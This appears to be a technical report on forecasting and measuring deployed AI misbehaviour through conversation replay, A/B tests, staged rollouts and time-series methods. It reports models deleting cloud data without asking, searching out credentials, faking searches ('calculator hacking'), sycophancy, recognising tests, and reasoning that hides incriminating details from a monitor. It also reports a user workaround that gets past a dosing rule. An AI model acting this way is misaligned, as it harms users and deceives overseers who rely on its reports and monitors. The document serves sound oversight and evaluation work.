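Williams and colleagues used 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded business accounts and chats with file attachments. Eleven of the 20 categories of misbehaviour were disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others were forms of deception. The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the results. For the earlier models, it worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

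The team compared the forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's hard-prompt tests, which use real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved and cover only some of the disallowed content. For the second, the team assumed each rate would not change from the previous model.

| Test | Replay | Simpler forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 (hard prompts) |
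| Right direction, all changes | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 (hard prompts) |
| Better estimate of GPT-5.4's rate | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 (hard prompts) |
| Better estimate of GPT-5.4's rate | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 (no change) |

The first row is replay's best result, and it pools three changes of model. Three of the hard-prompt tests' six misses concern extremism. No model failed any extremism prompt, so the tests predicted no change each time. Without extremism, replay's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. The extremism misses still reflect a real weakness, because the test set has become too easy.

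Replay had no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change (p = 0.66, where a small value would have favoured replay). The team scored each forecast rate $p$ against the $K$ cases found in $N$ live replies:

$$\text{score} = -\frac{K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)}{N}.$$

Lower scores are better, and large errors on common behaviours affect the score most. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. Replay was closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

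An operator can't use that pattern directly, because it doesn't learn which categories changed until after release. Beforehand, it has only forecasts, some of which differ from the current rate. For GPT-5.4, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and the live rate then moved in the predicted direction for only five of them.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and live rates on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to achieve here because some categories are a hundred times as common as others, and any sensible forecast would reflect those differences. On their published rates for GPT-5.4, the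 correlation is roughly 0.87 for replay and about the same for a forecast that copies GPT-5.2's rates.

The worst forecast concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies. The rate was forecast to fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2 after release.

Calculator hacking also provides the main evidence that the audit in step 3 works. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit detected it when the team simulated that release in retrospect. With GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 live conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. The team concludes that none occurred at a rate above about 0.003%, since a behaviour that common would have produced about 20 cases, and very rarely fewer than 10. But this assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at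 least 10 times, and one success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence for that.

### When the forecasts were frozen

Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, after release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The published results use the April forecasts.

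Compared with the hard-prompt estimates, the March forecasts gave p = 0.13 and the updated April forecasts gave p = 0.006. After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes, one that had weakened the hard-prompt estimates and one that had made the "no change" forecast look worse than it was. Correcting the first mistake raised the April p-value to 0.047, and the team says nobody should treat this result as confirmation. Readers can judge these changes only because the team kept every dated version of the forecast, which an operator can also do with almost no effort.

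### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the old conversations differ from the new ones, or because the simulation differs from live use. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. Writing $r(X \to Y)$ for the rate when model $X$ answers prefixes from model $Y$'s conversations, the forecast error splits into two factors:

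$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_{\text{live}}(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_{\text{live}}(5.4)}.$$

The first factor measures the effect of using older conversations, and the second measures flaws in the simulation. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. The calculator-hacking forecast was 21 times too low, and older conversations accounted for a factor of about 2.5 at most, so the simulation must have accounted for a factor of at least 8. The team suspects the cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software that generated the test replies and the software that served users.

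Before any change, an operator can run the same check by replaying the current version on its own recent traffic and comparing the result with the live rate. If the medicine assistant gives dosing advice in 2.0% of live replies but 1.2% of replayed ones, the replay is missing something, perhaps a stored memory or a filter. The operator should find what is missing before testing the new line.

Realistic tests are harder to run when the model uses tools, because its next step depends on files and websites that may have changed, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. For about 120,000 internal coding sessions, Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.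 When a judge compared real and simulated continuations side by side, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of conventional tests. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how it might be graded or monitored in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but in 62–76% of samples from conventional alignment tests.

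The gap was wider when OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of cases and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's did in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions. Those sessions came from a mix of models, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. Still, a model may recognize a replayed task as a test, so the operator should measure how often this happens for each version it compares.

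### Replay with public conversations

A new operator has no past conversations to replay, and outside researchers can't see a company's logs. Both could use WildChat instead, a dataset of a million ChatGPT conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered it by offering people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect their chats anonymously.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with three GPT-5-series models. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

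*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to its live rate, although the original chats contain nothing like it. But the 95% range for the errors reached a factor of about 11, and errors were much larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents than for the rest. These larger errors are to be expected, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages and all date from 2023 or 2024.

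For the medicine assistant, WildChat could supply some realistic health questions before launch, but not a trustworthy baseline of 2.0%, because people asked those questions to a general chatbot with no medical purpose. Once the assistant has a few weeks of its own traffic, the operator should use that traffic instead.

### Replaying a prompt or guardrail change

Replay works well for testing a prompt change, because the operator can run the old and new versions on the same prefixes and compare the replies in pairs. Suppose the operator replays 10,000 past questions about medicine and uses a grader that makes no mistakes.

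| | New version gives dosing advice | New version doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version gives dosing advice | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Old version doesn't | 30 | 9,770 | 9,800 |
| Total | 110 | 9,890 | 10,000 |

The rate falls from 2.0% to 1.1%. With $b = 120$ pairs that improved, $c = 30$ that got worse and $n = 10{,}000$ in all, the 95% margin of error for that fall is

$$\frac{1.96\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n} \approx 0.24 \text{ percentage points}.$$

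Two separate samples of 10,000 questions would give a margin of 0.34 points, so pairing helps about as much as doubling the sample. The operator can also use the pairs to choose which replies to read. The 120 improved replies should mostly contain label information and referrals to a pharmacist. If they are mostly refusals, the rule is working in the wrong way. The 30 worse replies may be due to chance, and a second run of the old version would help the operator check.

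Pairing can also reduce the effect of an imperfect simulation. If replay understates dosing advice by the same proportion for both versions, the operator can forecast the new live rate by multiplying the current one by the ratio of the new replay rate to the old. With a current live rate of 2.0% and replay rates of 1.6% for the old version and 0.88% for the new, the forecast is $2.0\% \times 0.88/1.6 = 1.1\%$. On harassment, this adjustment would have raised the forecast for GPT-5.4 from 36.5 to about 54 per 100,000, much closer to the live rate of 63.4. But it improves only four of the nine forecasts for which the published figures allow the calculation. The operator should choose its method before seeing live results and keep to it.

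OpenAI made a paired comparison of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 internal coding tasks, running each model with its own system prompt. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's continuations and 34 of Astra's for severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The difference is too large to be chance. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found in other tests that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating details. Some of the drop could therefore be misbehaviour the monitor missed. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching out credentials, an increase that the total doesn't show.

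To test a change to a guardrail, the operator may not need to generate new replies. It can run the old and new filters on the same stored replies and count the ones they treat differently. If the filter sends replies back for rewriting or to another model, the replay has to include that step. Zhou also suggests a shadow deployment, like the one Anthropic ran for its classifiers. This uses current questions instead of older ones, but doubles the computing cost while it runs.

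### What a single reply leaves out

Replay stops after one reply, so it can't show how users react. Suppose each of the 10,000 prefixes comes from a different conversation, and a third of the users behind the 120 improved pairs ask again and get dosing advice. Then 150 conversations contain dosing advice instead of 110, and more than two fifths of the improvement is lost. Replay can also overstate the effect of wrong refusals, because some users rephrase a permitted question and get their answer on the second try.

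Williams and colleagues found little gain from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting the effects of new models. Users have more reason to push back against a rule that withholds something they want than against a new model.

The prefixes also contain the old version's earlier replies. If the old version worked out a dose in its second message and the user then asks about tomorrow's dose, the new version can decline only by contradicting advice that appears to be its own. After release, it would more often have declined the first dose request. Reporting results separately for first messages and later ones would show whether this matters.

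Replay misses rare behaviours too. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. New features can also attract requests that no past conversation contains.

Simulated users can fill part of the gap. In some of its mental health tests for Astra, OpenAI has another model play the user and respond to each reply, then grades every assistant message instead of only the last. Those simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so the failure rates don't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. The medicine operator could instead start from real conversations and tell the simulated user to behave like a typical person. It can then compare the simulated users with the real users in its logs whom the old version refused. If the simulated users rephrase or give up at very different rates, the operator shouldn't use them to forecast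 the effect of the new rule.

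## Releasing the change in stages with a comparison group

Only live use shows how people respond to a new rule. An operator can limit the risk with a staged rollout, which releases the rule to more users in steps. To measure the rule's effect, the operator needs an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version over the same period. Changes in traffic then affect both groups alike, so the difference between the groups estimates the effect. To find out whether the effect lasts, the operator keeps a holdback group on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one.

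The dosing plan does all of this, with stages at 10%, 50% and 90% of users and a final 10% held back. Because the plan picks each group at random, every stage is also an A/B test. A rollout that starts with staff is not an A/B test, because staff differ from other users, but it can still catch faults if staff use the same version that users will get. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic promised to move more of its staff to the exact public build.

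Live results can contradict offline ones. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports A/B tests on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks, yet users rated the agent 7.8% lower when it ran on GPT-5. A live test can also mislead if it measures the wrong things, as OpenAI found when its A/B tests favoured the sycophantic GPT-4o.

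### How fast to widen the release

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes how LinkedIn releases changes to its website. Its teams used to reach all users in about four steps and spend about six days on each, whatever the step was for. The paper recommends moving quickly through the small steps, which exist to catch harm, and then spending at least a week at 50%, where the measurement is most precise. If a share $q$ of users has the new version, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to $1/(q(1-q))$. This factor is 4 at 50% and 11.1 at 10%, so a test at 10% needs about 2.8 times as many users in total for the same precision.

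This argument is weaker for an AI operator, because it depends on measuring every user at no cost. LinkedIn records clicks and revenue automatically, but an AI operator has to pay for grading. If the medicine operator can afford to grade 15,000 replies per version, it gets about the same precision at 10% as at 50%. The larger stage mainly helps with measuring small groups of questions. If 5% of medicine questions concern children, two weeks at 10% yield 1,000 such questions under the new line, and one week at 50% yields 2,500.

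A long test on a small share of users can also do more harm than a short test on a large share. Exposing 10% of users to a change for two weeks is equivalent to exposing all users for 1.4 days, while exposing 50% for two days is equivalent to exposing all users for one day. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a change that cuts revenue by 1% would lose more money in two weeks at 10% than in two days at 50%, and the longer test would still not detect the loss.

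LinkedIn automated the decision to widen a release. Its algorithm multiplies the estimated impact by the share of traffic that the change affects and by the proposed share of users, then compares the result with a limit. Xu and colleagues tried it on data from 484 past experiments. At the 5% stage, it recommended widening 58% of the experiments after one day, and a full week of data never reversed those recommendations. But all 484 had spent at least a week at 50%, so the sample leaves out changes that engineers had stopped early. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes a similar method, which picks the largest next step that keeps the probability of harm below a threshold, or returns the share of users to zero.

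A medicine assistant shouldn't copy LinkedIn's settings. LinkedIn tolerated up to a 20% chance of releasing a harmful change to more users but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one, because it could spot bad changes quickly. If the results were still unclear after a week, its algorithm recommended expanding the release anyway. For a health product, unclear results are a reason to stay at the current stage and collect more data.

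### Choosing what to randomise

The operator can assign versions to replies, conversations, users or whole organisations.

| Unit | Where it works | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Questions about the effect of one message | A user who asks again may get the other version |
| Conversation | Separate tasks in a system without memory | The same person meets both versions |
| User | Most policy changes | Several people may share an account |
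| Organisation | Teams that share accounts, documents or prompts | There are few units, so the test needs many more replies |

Randomising by reply would suit a narrow question, such as the effect of one uncivil message. For that, *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) suggests randomising the next message at a chosen point. But the dosing rule applies to every reply, and users react to it over several turns. If each reply had an even chance of coming from the old version, a user who didn't get a dose could ask again until a reply included one.

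Chen and colleagues randomised by conversation, so someone who returned to a conversation kept the same version but might get the other version in a new conversation. That was reasonable for separate coding tasks, but it wouldn't work for a medicine assistant with memory. If the old version tells a user on Monday to take two tablets and the system stores that, the new version may repeat it on Tuesday. The operator would then wrongly attribute the old version's advice to the new one.

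Randomising by user keeps each person's memory and habits within one version, but it requires a stable identity, which some visitors don't have. *AgentX* (2026), which describes automated experiments on the Kuaishou video app, assigns people by user ID, or by device if they aren't logged in. An advertising test in *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) randomised identifiable users by ID and everyone else by request. A medicine operator that mixes units like this should report the groups separately, because anonymous users may see both versions.

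Several people may also share an account. If a hospital ward uses one login, randomising by account at least keeps the ward on one version. If nurses have their own accounts but share saved prompts and memory, the operator should randomise by ward or hospital.

### How many replies the test needs

A sample-size calculation needs an acceptable risk of each kind of error. The usual choices are a two-sided 5% significance level, which gives a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the planned size. For two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of replies in each group, or arm, is

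$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% level and 80% power. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.0%, the bracket is $0.0196+0.0099=0.0295$, so $n = 7.85\times0.0295/0.01^2$, or about 2,300 medicine replies per arm.

That figure assumes perfect labels. With the imperfect grader described earlier, the observed rates are 2.78% and 1.89%, and the same formula gives about 4,500.

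It also assumes that replies are independent, but someone who asks for a personal dose once is likely to do so again. If each user contributes $m$ replies and the correlation between replies to the same user is $\rho$, the operator has to multiply the sample size by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$. With three replies per user and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.4, so the test needs about 6,300 replies per arm, from 2,100 users. Ignoring the correlation would raise the false-positive rate from 5% to almost 10%.

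| Fall to detect | Labels | Replies | Medicine replies per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | Perfect | Independent | 2,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.0% | Imperfect grader | Independent | 4,500 |
| 2.0% to 1.0% | Imperfect grader | Three per user | 6,300 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | Perfect | Three per user | 15,100 |

The dosing plan's figure of 15,000 replies comes from the last row, because the plan treats half a point as the smallest worthwhile fall. That many replies is enough only if the pharmacists check the grader's flags. With the grader's labels alone, the test would need about 27,700 replies.

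Adding users improves precision more than collecting the same number of extra replies from existing users. Xu and colleagues found that a LinkedIn test on 10% of users for one week was much more precise than one on 5% for two weeks, though most of the staff they asked thought the longer test was more likely to reach significance. If the same people return in the second week, so that each contributes six replies instead of three, the design effect rises from 1.4 to 2.0, and the same number of replies contains 30% less information.

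For the same reason, randomising by organisation requires a much larger sample. If each hospital contributes 500 replies, even a correlation of 0.02 gives a design effect of 11. The required sample rises from 4,500 replies per arm to almost 50,000, or 99 hospitals in each arm. An operator with 20 hospital customers can't run that test and would have to accept some mixing between the groups.

Predicted ratings can reduce the number of people who need to give real ones. Only about 5% of the OpenHands sessions received a rating, so Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict the missing ratings and combined the predicted and actual ratings using prediction-powered inference. They report confidence intervals about 40% narrower on average. That is surprisingly large, because the best such method reduces an interval to about $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of its original width, where $r$ is the correlation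 between predicted and actual ratings. Their model's correlation was 0.29, which should make the intervals only about 4% narrower. An operator should check the gain on its own data before relying on it to plan a smaller test.

### Showing that wrong refusals have not risen too much

Metrics for unwanted side effects, such as wrong refusals, need a different test. Suppose the operator checks 500 permitted questions per arm and finds 15 wrong refusals under the old version and 22 under the new one. The increase from 3.0% to 4.4% isn't statistically significant, but the sample is too small to reliably detect a change of that size. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 3.7.

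Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports an unclear result of this kind. Users of a new code-suggestion model accepted and kept slightly fewer characters than users of the previous system, but the difference wasn't significant. According to the report, such a result doesn't show that two versions are equivalent. The team also checks the width of the confidence interval and delays a release when the interval doesn't rule out a loss.

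A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It starts from the assumption that the new version is worse by at least the margin, and the operator has to produce enough evidence to reject that. In practice, the new version passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin. If wrong refusals really stay at $p = 3.0\%$ and the margin is $\Delta = 1$ percentage point, the sample for 80% power is

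$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{7.85\times0.0582}{0.01^2} \approx 4{,}600$$

permitted questions per arm. With three per user and the same correlation as before, this becomes about 6,400.

These figures assume that the new line causes no extra wrong refusals, but the operator forecasts a rise to 3.5%. That is only half a percentage point below the limit, so the test would need about 19,700 questions per arm, or 27,600 with three per user. With the planned 15,000, a change that performed exactly as forecast would pass only about half the time. The operator should therefore wait to judge this metric until the 50% stage, when each arm receives 50,000 medicine replies a week.

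Grader errors shrink the measured difference, which makes an improvement harder to show but a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If a grader catches 70% of wrong refusals and has no false flags, a true rise of 1.3 points is measured as 0.9. The operator has to correct the rates before applying the margin, or reduce the margin by the same factor.

### Checking that the result can be trusted

**Group sizes.** If the operator plans an even split of 20,000 users and finds 10,300 in one group and 9,700 in the other, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about once in 50,000 splits. Something is removing users from one group or sending them to the wrong one. For example, the logging software may be dropping conversations in which a filter blocked the reply, which would also make wrong refusals look rarer. The operator should compare the number of users assigned to each version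 rather than the number of replies, which can legitimately differ because a user who is refused may ask again.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) reports that Spotify won't release a change based on an experiment that fails this check. Spotify also tests whether the groups already differed before the change. AgentX makes a similar comparison before it assigns traffic, and runs experiments on separate groups of users so that one experiment can't affect another's result.

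**Repeated looks.** An ordinary significance test is valid only if the operator checks the result once, at a planned sample size. If the operator tests the dosing result every day for 14 days and stops at the first significant difference, the chance of a false positive is about 22%. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) point out in *Always Valid Inference* that someone who keeps testing indefinitely is certain to find a significant difference eventually, even between two identical versions. In a simulated survey experiment, *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tested for a nonexistent effect after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The false positive rate rose far above 5% with ordinary p-values but stayed below 5% with a method designed for repeated testing.

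Johari and colleagues describe such a method. After $n$ observations, it calculates how much better the data fit a range of possible effects than no effect:

$$\Lambda_n = \int \frac{f_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{f_0(x_1,\dots,x_n)}\,dH(\theta),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability of the data if the effect is $\theta$, and $H$ gives the weight of each possible effect. The experimenter can stop as soon as this ratio reaches 20. If there is no effect, the ratio has an average value of 1 at every look, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This keeps false positives at or below 5% however often anyone looks.

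*Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes building the equivalent for confidence intervals into Adobe's testing service. These intervals are typically at least one and a half times as wide as ordinary ones from the same data, so they make sense only where early stopping matters. For the dosing rule, the operator could monitor wrong refusals daily with a sequential test and test dosing advice once, after the planned two weeks. In their simulations, Schultzberg and colleagues similarly check for signs of harm repeatedly and test for success once.

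The appropriate correction for testing many metrics depends on how the operator will use the results. If any one of several improvements would count as success, the operator needs a stricter significance level. In the Copilot report, the new model and its accompanying software changes reduced the number of suggestions each user dismissed by 10.06%, but the result was no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of metrics.

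With cost metrics, by contrast, adding more tests makes a false success less likely if a change has to pass every non-inferiority test. Schultzberg and colleagues prove that the significance level then needs no correction. But more tests also make a harmless change more likely to fail. With ten independent cost metrics, each tested at 80% power, a harmless change would pass all ten less than 11% of the time. The paper recommends dividing the allowed 20% risk of a miss among the tests. With one target metric and one cost metric, each test then needs 90% power, which raises the number of permitted questions required from 4,600 to about 6,100. With five cost metrics, the number would be about 8,400.

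The operator will also want to watch dozens of behaviours without writing a test plan for each. LinkedIn monitors over 100 metrics and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among its alarms, at 10%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest one that is no greater than 0.1 times its rank, divided by the number of metrics. That result and every result with a smaller p-value count as alarms. With 100 metrics, if only one result is unusual, it needs a p-value of 0.001 or less to count as an alarm.

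The first day of a test over-represents people who use the assistant often, and effects can shrink or grow as people get used to a change. Xu and colleagues advise running the 50% stage for at least a full week, and longer if the effect is still changing. Most experiments in the Copilot report ran for at least seven days, some for 14, and the shortest for five.

Two weeks may be too short for users to learn how to get around the dosing rule. A holdback group can show whether they do so later, but in LinkedIn's experience most long holdbacks produce no useful findings because nobody had decided what they were for. The medicine operator's purpose is to check at 30 and 90 days whether the gap in dosing advice is still there.

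A holdback group can also measure the combined effect of several changes. The Copilot team improved its system in two phases and declined to multiply the two results because the experiments had different users, dates and comparison versions. Keeping one group on the original version throughout would have measured the combined effect directly. But that group would have missed every fix along the way, which matters much more for a safety rule than for code suggestions.

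### When users share a workaround

An A/B test assumes that one group's version doesn't affect the other group. That assumption can fail when the change blocks something people want. Suppose a user on the new version discovers that the assistant will work out a dose if the request is for "a character in my story", and posts the trick on a forum. Other users on the new version copy it, as do some on the old version, where it works even better.

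Neither rate in the test is now the one the operator needs. The old version would produce dosing advice in 2.0% of medicine replies if nobody had the rule, but copying raises this to 2.1%. The new version produces it in 1.3% while only half the users have the rule. Once everyone has it, more people look for workarounds and the rate rises to 1.5%. The A/B test therefore shows a fall of 0.8 percentage points, while the full release achieves a fall of 0.5.

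People can also move between the groups. A nurse who can't get a dose from her own account may ask a colleague whose account has the old version. This lowers the rate in one group and raises it in the other, so the rule looks more effective than it is.

Randomising larger units, such as hospitals, reduces the mixing and would put the nurse and her colleague in the same group, but it wouldn't stop a trick from spreading on a public forum. The operator can look for this by searching both groups' messages for the wording of known workarounds. It can also compare people who join the new version at the 50% stage with those who joined at 10%. If the later group gets round the rule more often in its first week than the earlier group did, and the old version's rate hasn't risen similarly, the knowledge has probably spread from other users. If the rate rises only among people who have had the rule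 for weeks, they are more likely to be learning individually.

### Withholding a safeguard from some users

The dosing rule is meant to prevent harm, so keeping 10% of users on the old version raises an ethical problem. A critic would say that an operator that believes in its safeguard shouldn't withhold it, especially from people who don't know they are in a test. Users who agree to data collection haven't necessarily agreed to a weaker safeguard. The users in the study by Chen and colleagues had opted in to statistical analysis, but they risked nothing worse than a less helpful coding agent.

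A comparison group is justified because nobody yet knows whether the safeguard does more good than harm. The new line might leave parents without an answer about a child's medicine, and the operator might not notice without a comparison group. Medical researchers call genuine uncertainty about which of two treatments is better equipoise, and generally regard it as a condition for randomising patients. The comparison group is also no worse off than every user was the week before. In OpenAI's early A/B tests of GPT-5, for instance, some users stayed on the more sycophantic GPT-4o.

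Both sides should look at the whole release schedule, because a slow rollout also withholds a safeguard. If the rule lowers the share of replies that give dosing advice by one percentage point, each design allows the following number of extra replies with such advice, compared with immediate release to everyone.

| Design | Extra replies with dosing advice |
|---|---|
| 10% of users have the rule for two weeks | 1,800 |
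| 50% have it for one week | 500 |
| 90% have it for 90 days | about 1,300 |
| 90% have it for one week | 100 |
| Four random quarters of users receive it, one each week | 1,500 |

The cautious first stage of the dosing plan leaves more people without the rule than the 90-day holdback does. A cautious start makes sense only if the rule might be dangerous. If the old behaviour is clearly the greater danger, the operator can start the release at 90% and hold back 10% for a week. The holdback group would then produce 10,000 medicine replies, more than the 6,300 needed to detect a one-point fall.

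In a staggered release, every group eventually gets the rule. The operator chooses the order at random, and the groups still waiting serve as the comparison. This may be fairer than a long holdback, but it isn't necessarily safer, as the last row of the table shows. There is also no comparison after the final group joins, so the operator can't tell whether the effect lasts.

Replay allows a comparison without withholding the change from any user. After full release, the operator can run the old version on current questions and grade its replies, which no user sees. But replay doesn't measure how users would react to those replies, and simulated users are a weaker substitute for real ones. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, argue that a test on real people is correct by design, whereas a test on simulated people depends on assumptions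 to be correct. They add that these assumptions are hardest to justify where simulation would be most useful.

A short randomised comparison is easy to defend for the dosing rule, because the rule is forecast to cause some extra wrong refusals. The 90-day holdback is harder to defend once two weeks of data show that the rule works and that its side effects are within the margin. Cutting the holdback group from 10% to 2% of users would reduce the extra dosing advice from about 1,300 replies to 260 and still provide 2,000 medicine replies a week. If the change fixed a confirmed failure to give emergency advice after an overdose, the operator should release it to everyone at once and accept a less certain measurement.

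## Estimating the effect without a comparison group

An operator can't always keep some users on the old version. If the medicine assistant has been withholding emergency advice after an overdose, the fix has to reach everyone the same day. A regulator may also set the timetable. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority gave the maker of the companion chatbot Replika 20 days to comply with its demands or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of revenue (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). Small deployments have too little traffic to split. A clinic whose assistant gives 300 medicine replies a week would need 42 weeks to collect the 12,600 replies an A/B test needs to detect a one-point fall. When a provider replaces a rented model, all of the operator's users may get the new one at the same time.

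Without a comparison group, the operator has to estimate how the old version would have performed on the new traffic. It can use data from earlier weeks, from a market that didn't get the change, or from a rerun of the old version after the release.

### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

A before-and-after comparison works only if the rate would have stayed the same without the policy change. In the ChatGPT data of Williams and colleagues, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during the life of one model than between successive models. An operator that saw such a change just after a release would probably have attributed it to the release.

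Sampling noise may explain some of this variation, along with traffic and OpenAI's updates to system prompts. The paper lists about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5 over 14 weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a harassment rate of 32 per 100,000 replies would mean four or five cases a week, and a count that small can double by chance. The finding is still a good reason to distrust a plain before-and-after comparison, because traffic, small adjustments and noise also affect the rates on an operator's own dashboard.

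Emergency fixes also look more effective than they are, because operators make them in response to bad weeks. Suppose the share of medicine replies with dosing advice varies between 1.6% and 2.4% from week to week, and someone writes a new rule right after a week at 2.4%. The rate will probably fall the following week whatever the rule does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Using a longer baseline that leaves out the bad week removes most of the error.

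The operator can also hold the mix of questions constant. In the flu-season example, the dashboard showed 1.75% although the new line had halved the rate of personal dosing advice in both groups, to 4% on dosing questions and 0.25% on the rest. Weighting these rates by the old mix, in which a fifth of the questions were about dosing, gives $0.2\times4\%+0.8\times0.25\%=1.0\%$, which is half the old rate. This works only if the questions within each group stay similar. If the flu brings in more parents asking about children, the dosing questions have changed, and the operator needs finer groups or a different method.

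### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series compares the rate after a change with a continuation of the earlier trend. For week $t$, with the change in week $t_0$, the usual model is

$$y_t = \alpha + \beta t + \theta D_t + \psi D_t\,(t-t_0) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $D_t$ is 0 before the change and 1 from then on. The old trend is $\beta$, the immediate jump is $\theta$, and $\psi$ is the change in slope afterwards. A rule that works at once and keeps working shows up in $\theta$. If users gradually learn to get round it, $\psi$ is positive.

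Suppose the rate of dosing advice had been falling by 0.05 percentage points a week before the new line, from 2.35% to 2.0% over eight weeks, and was 1.50%, 1.45%, 1.40% and 1.35% in the four weeks after it. The average fell by 0.75 points between the two periods. But if the old trend had continued, the rate would have been 1.95%, 1.90%, 1.85% and 1.80% in those four weeks, so the estimated effect of the new line is a fall of 0.45 points.

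The method assumes that the trend would have continued and that nothing else happened on the same date. The operator can test the first assumption by fitting the same model to data from before the release only, as if the change had happened at a placebo date, such as four weeks earlier. If placebo dates often produce jumps of 0.4 points, a jump of 0.45 at the real date is weak evidence of an effect. This test also guards against margins of error that are too narrow, which are common because high weeks tend to follow high weeks.

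No statistical test can show whether the second assumption holds. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used an interrupted time series to study how a forum for people with AI partners reacted to the release of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. OpenAI removed access to GPT-4o at the same time, and some users had treated that model as a companion. A sudden change in the forum's mood on that date could come from the new model, the loss of the old one, or both.

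The date of a change can also be uncertain. If a change reaches users gradually, a sudden effect looks like a change in slope. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) studies a writing feature that the platform tested on some users before its full launch. Its interrupted time series uses the start of those tests as the break, because using the launch would have left a six-month gap in which nobody outside the platform knew how the feature had changed. Measures such as the length and reading level of petitions began to rise faster after the tests started, as expected if the tests widened in steps. The results agreed with those from difference-in-differences and synthetic control, which both used the full launch date. Synthetic control builds a weighted blend of places without the change that matches the earlier history of the place that got it.

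### Control charts

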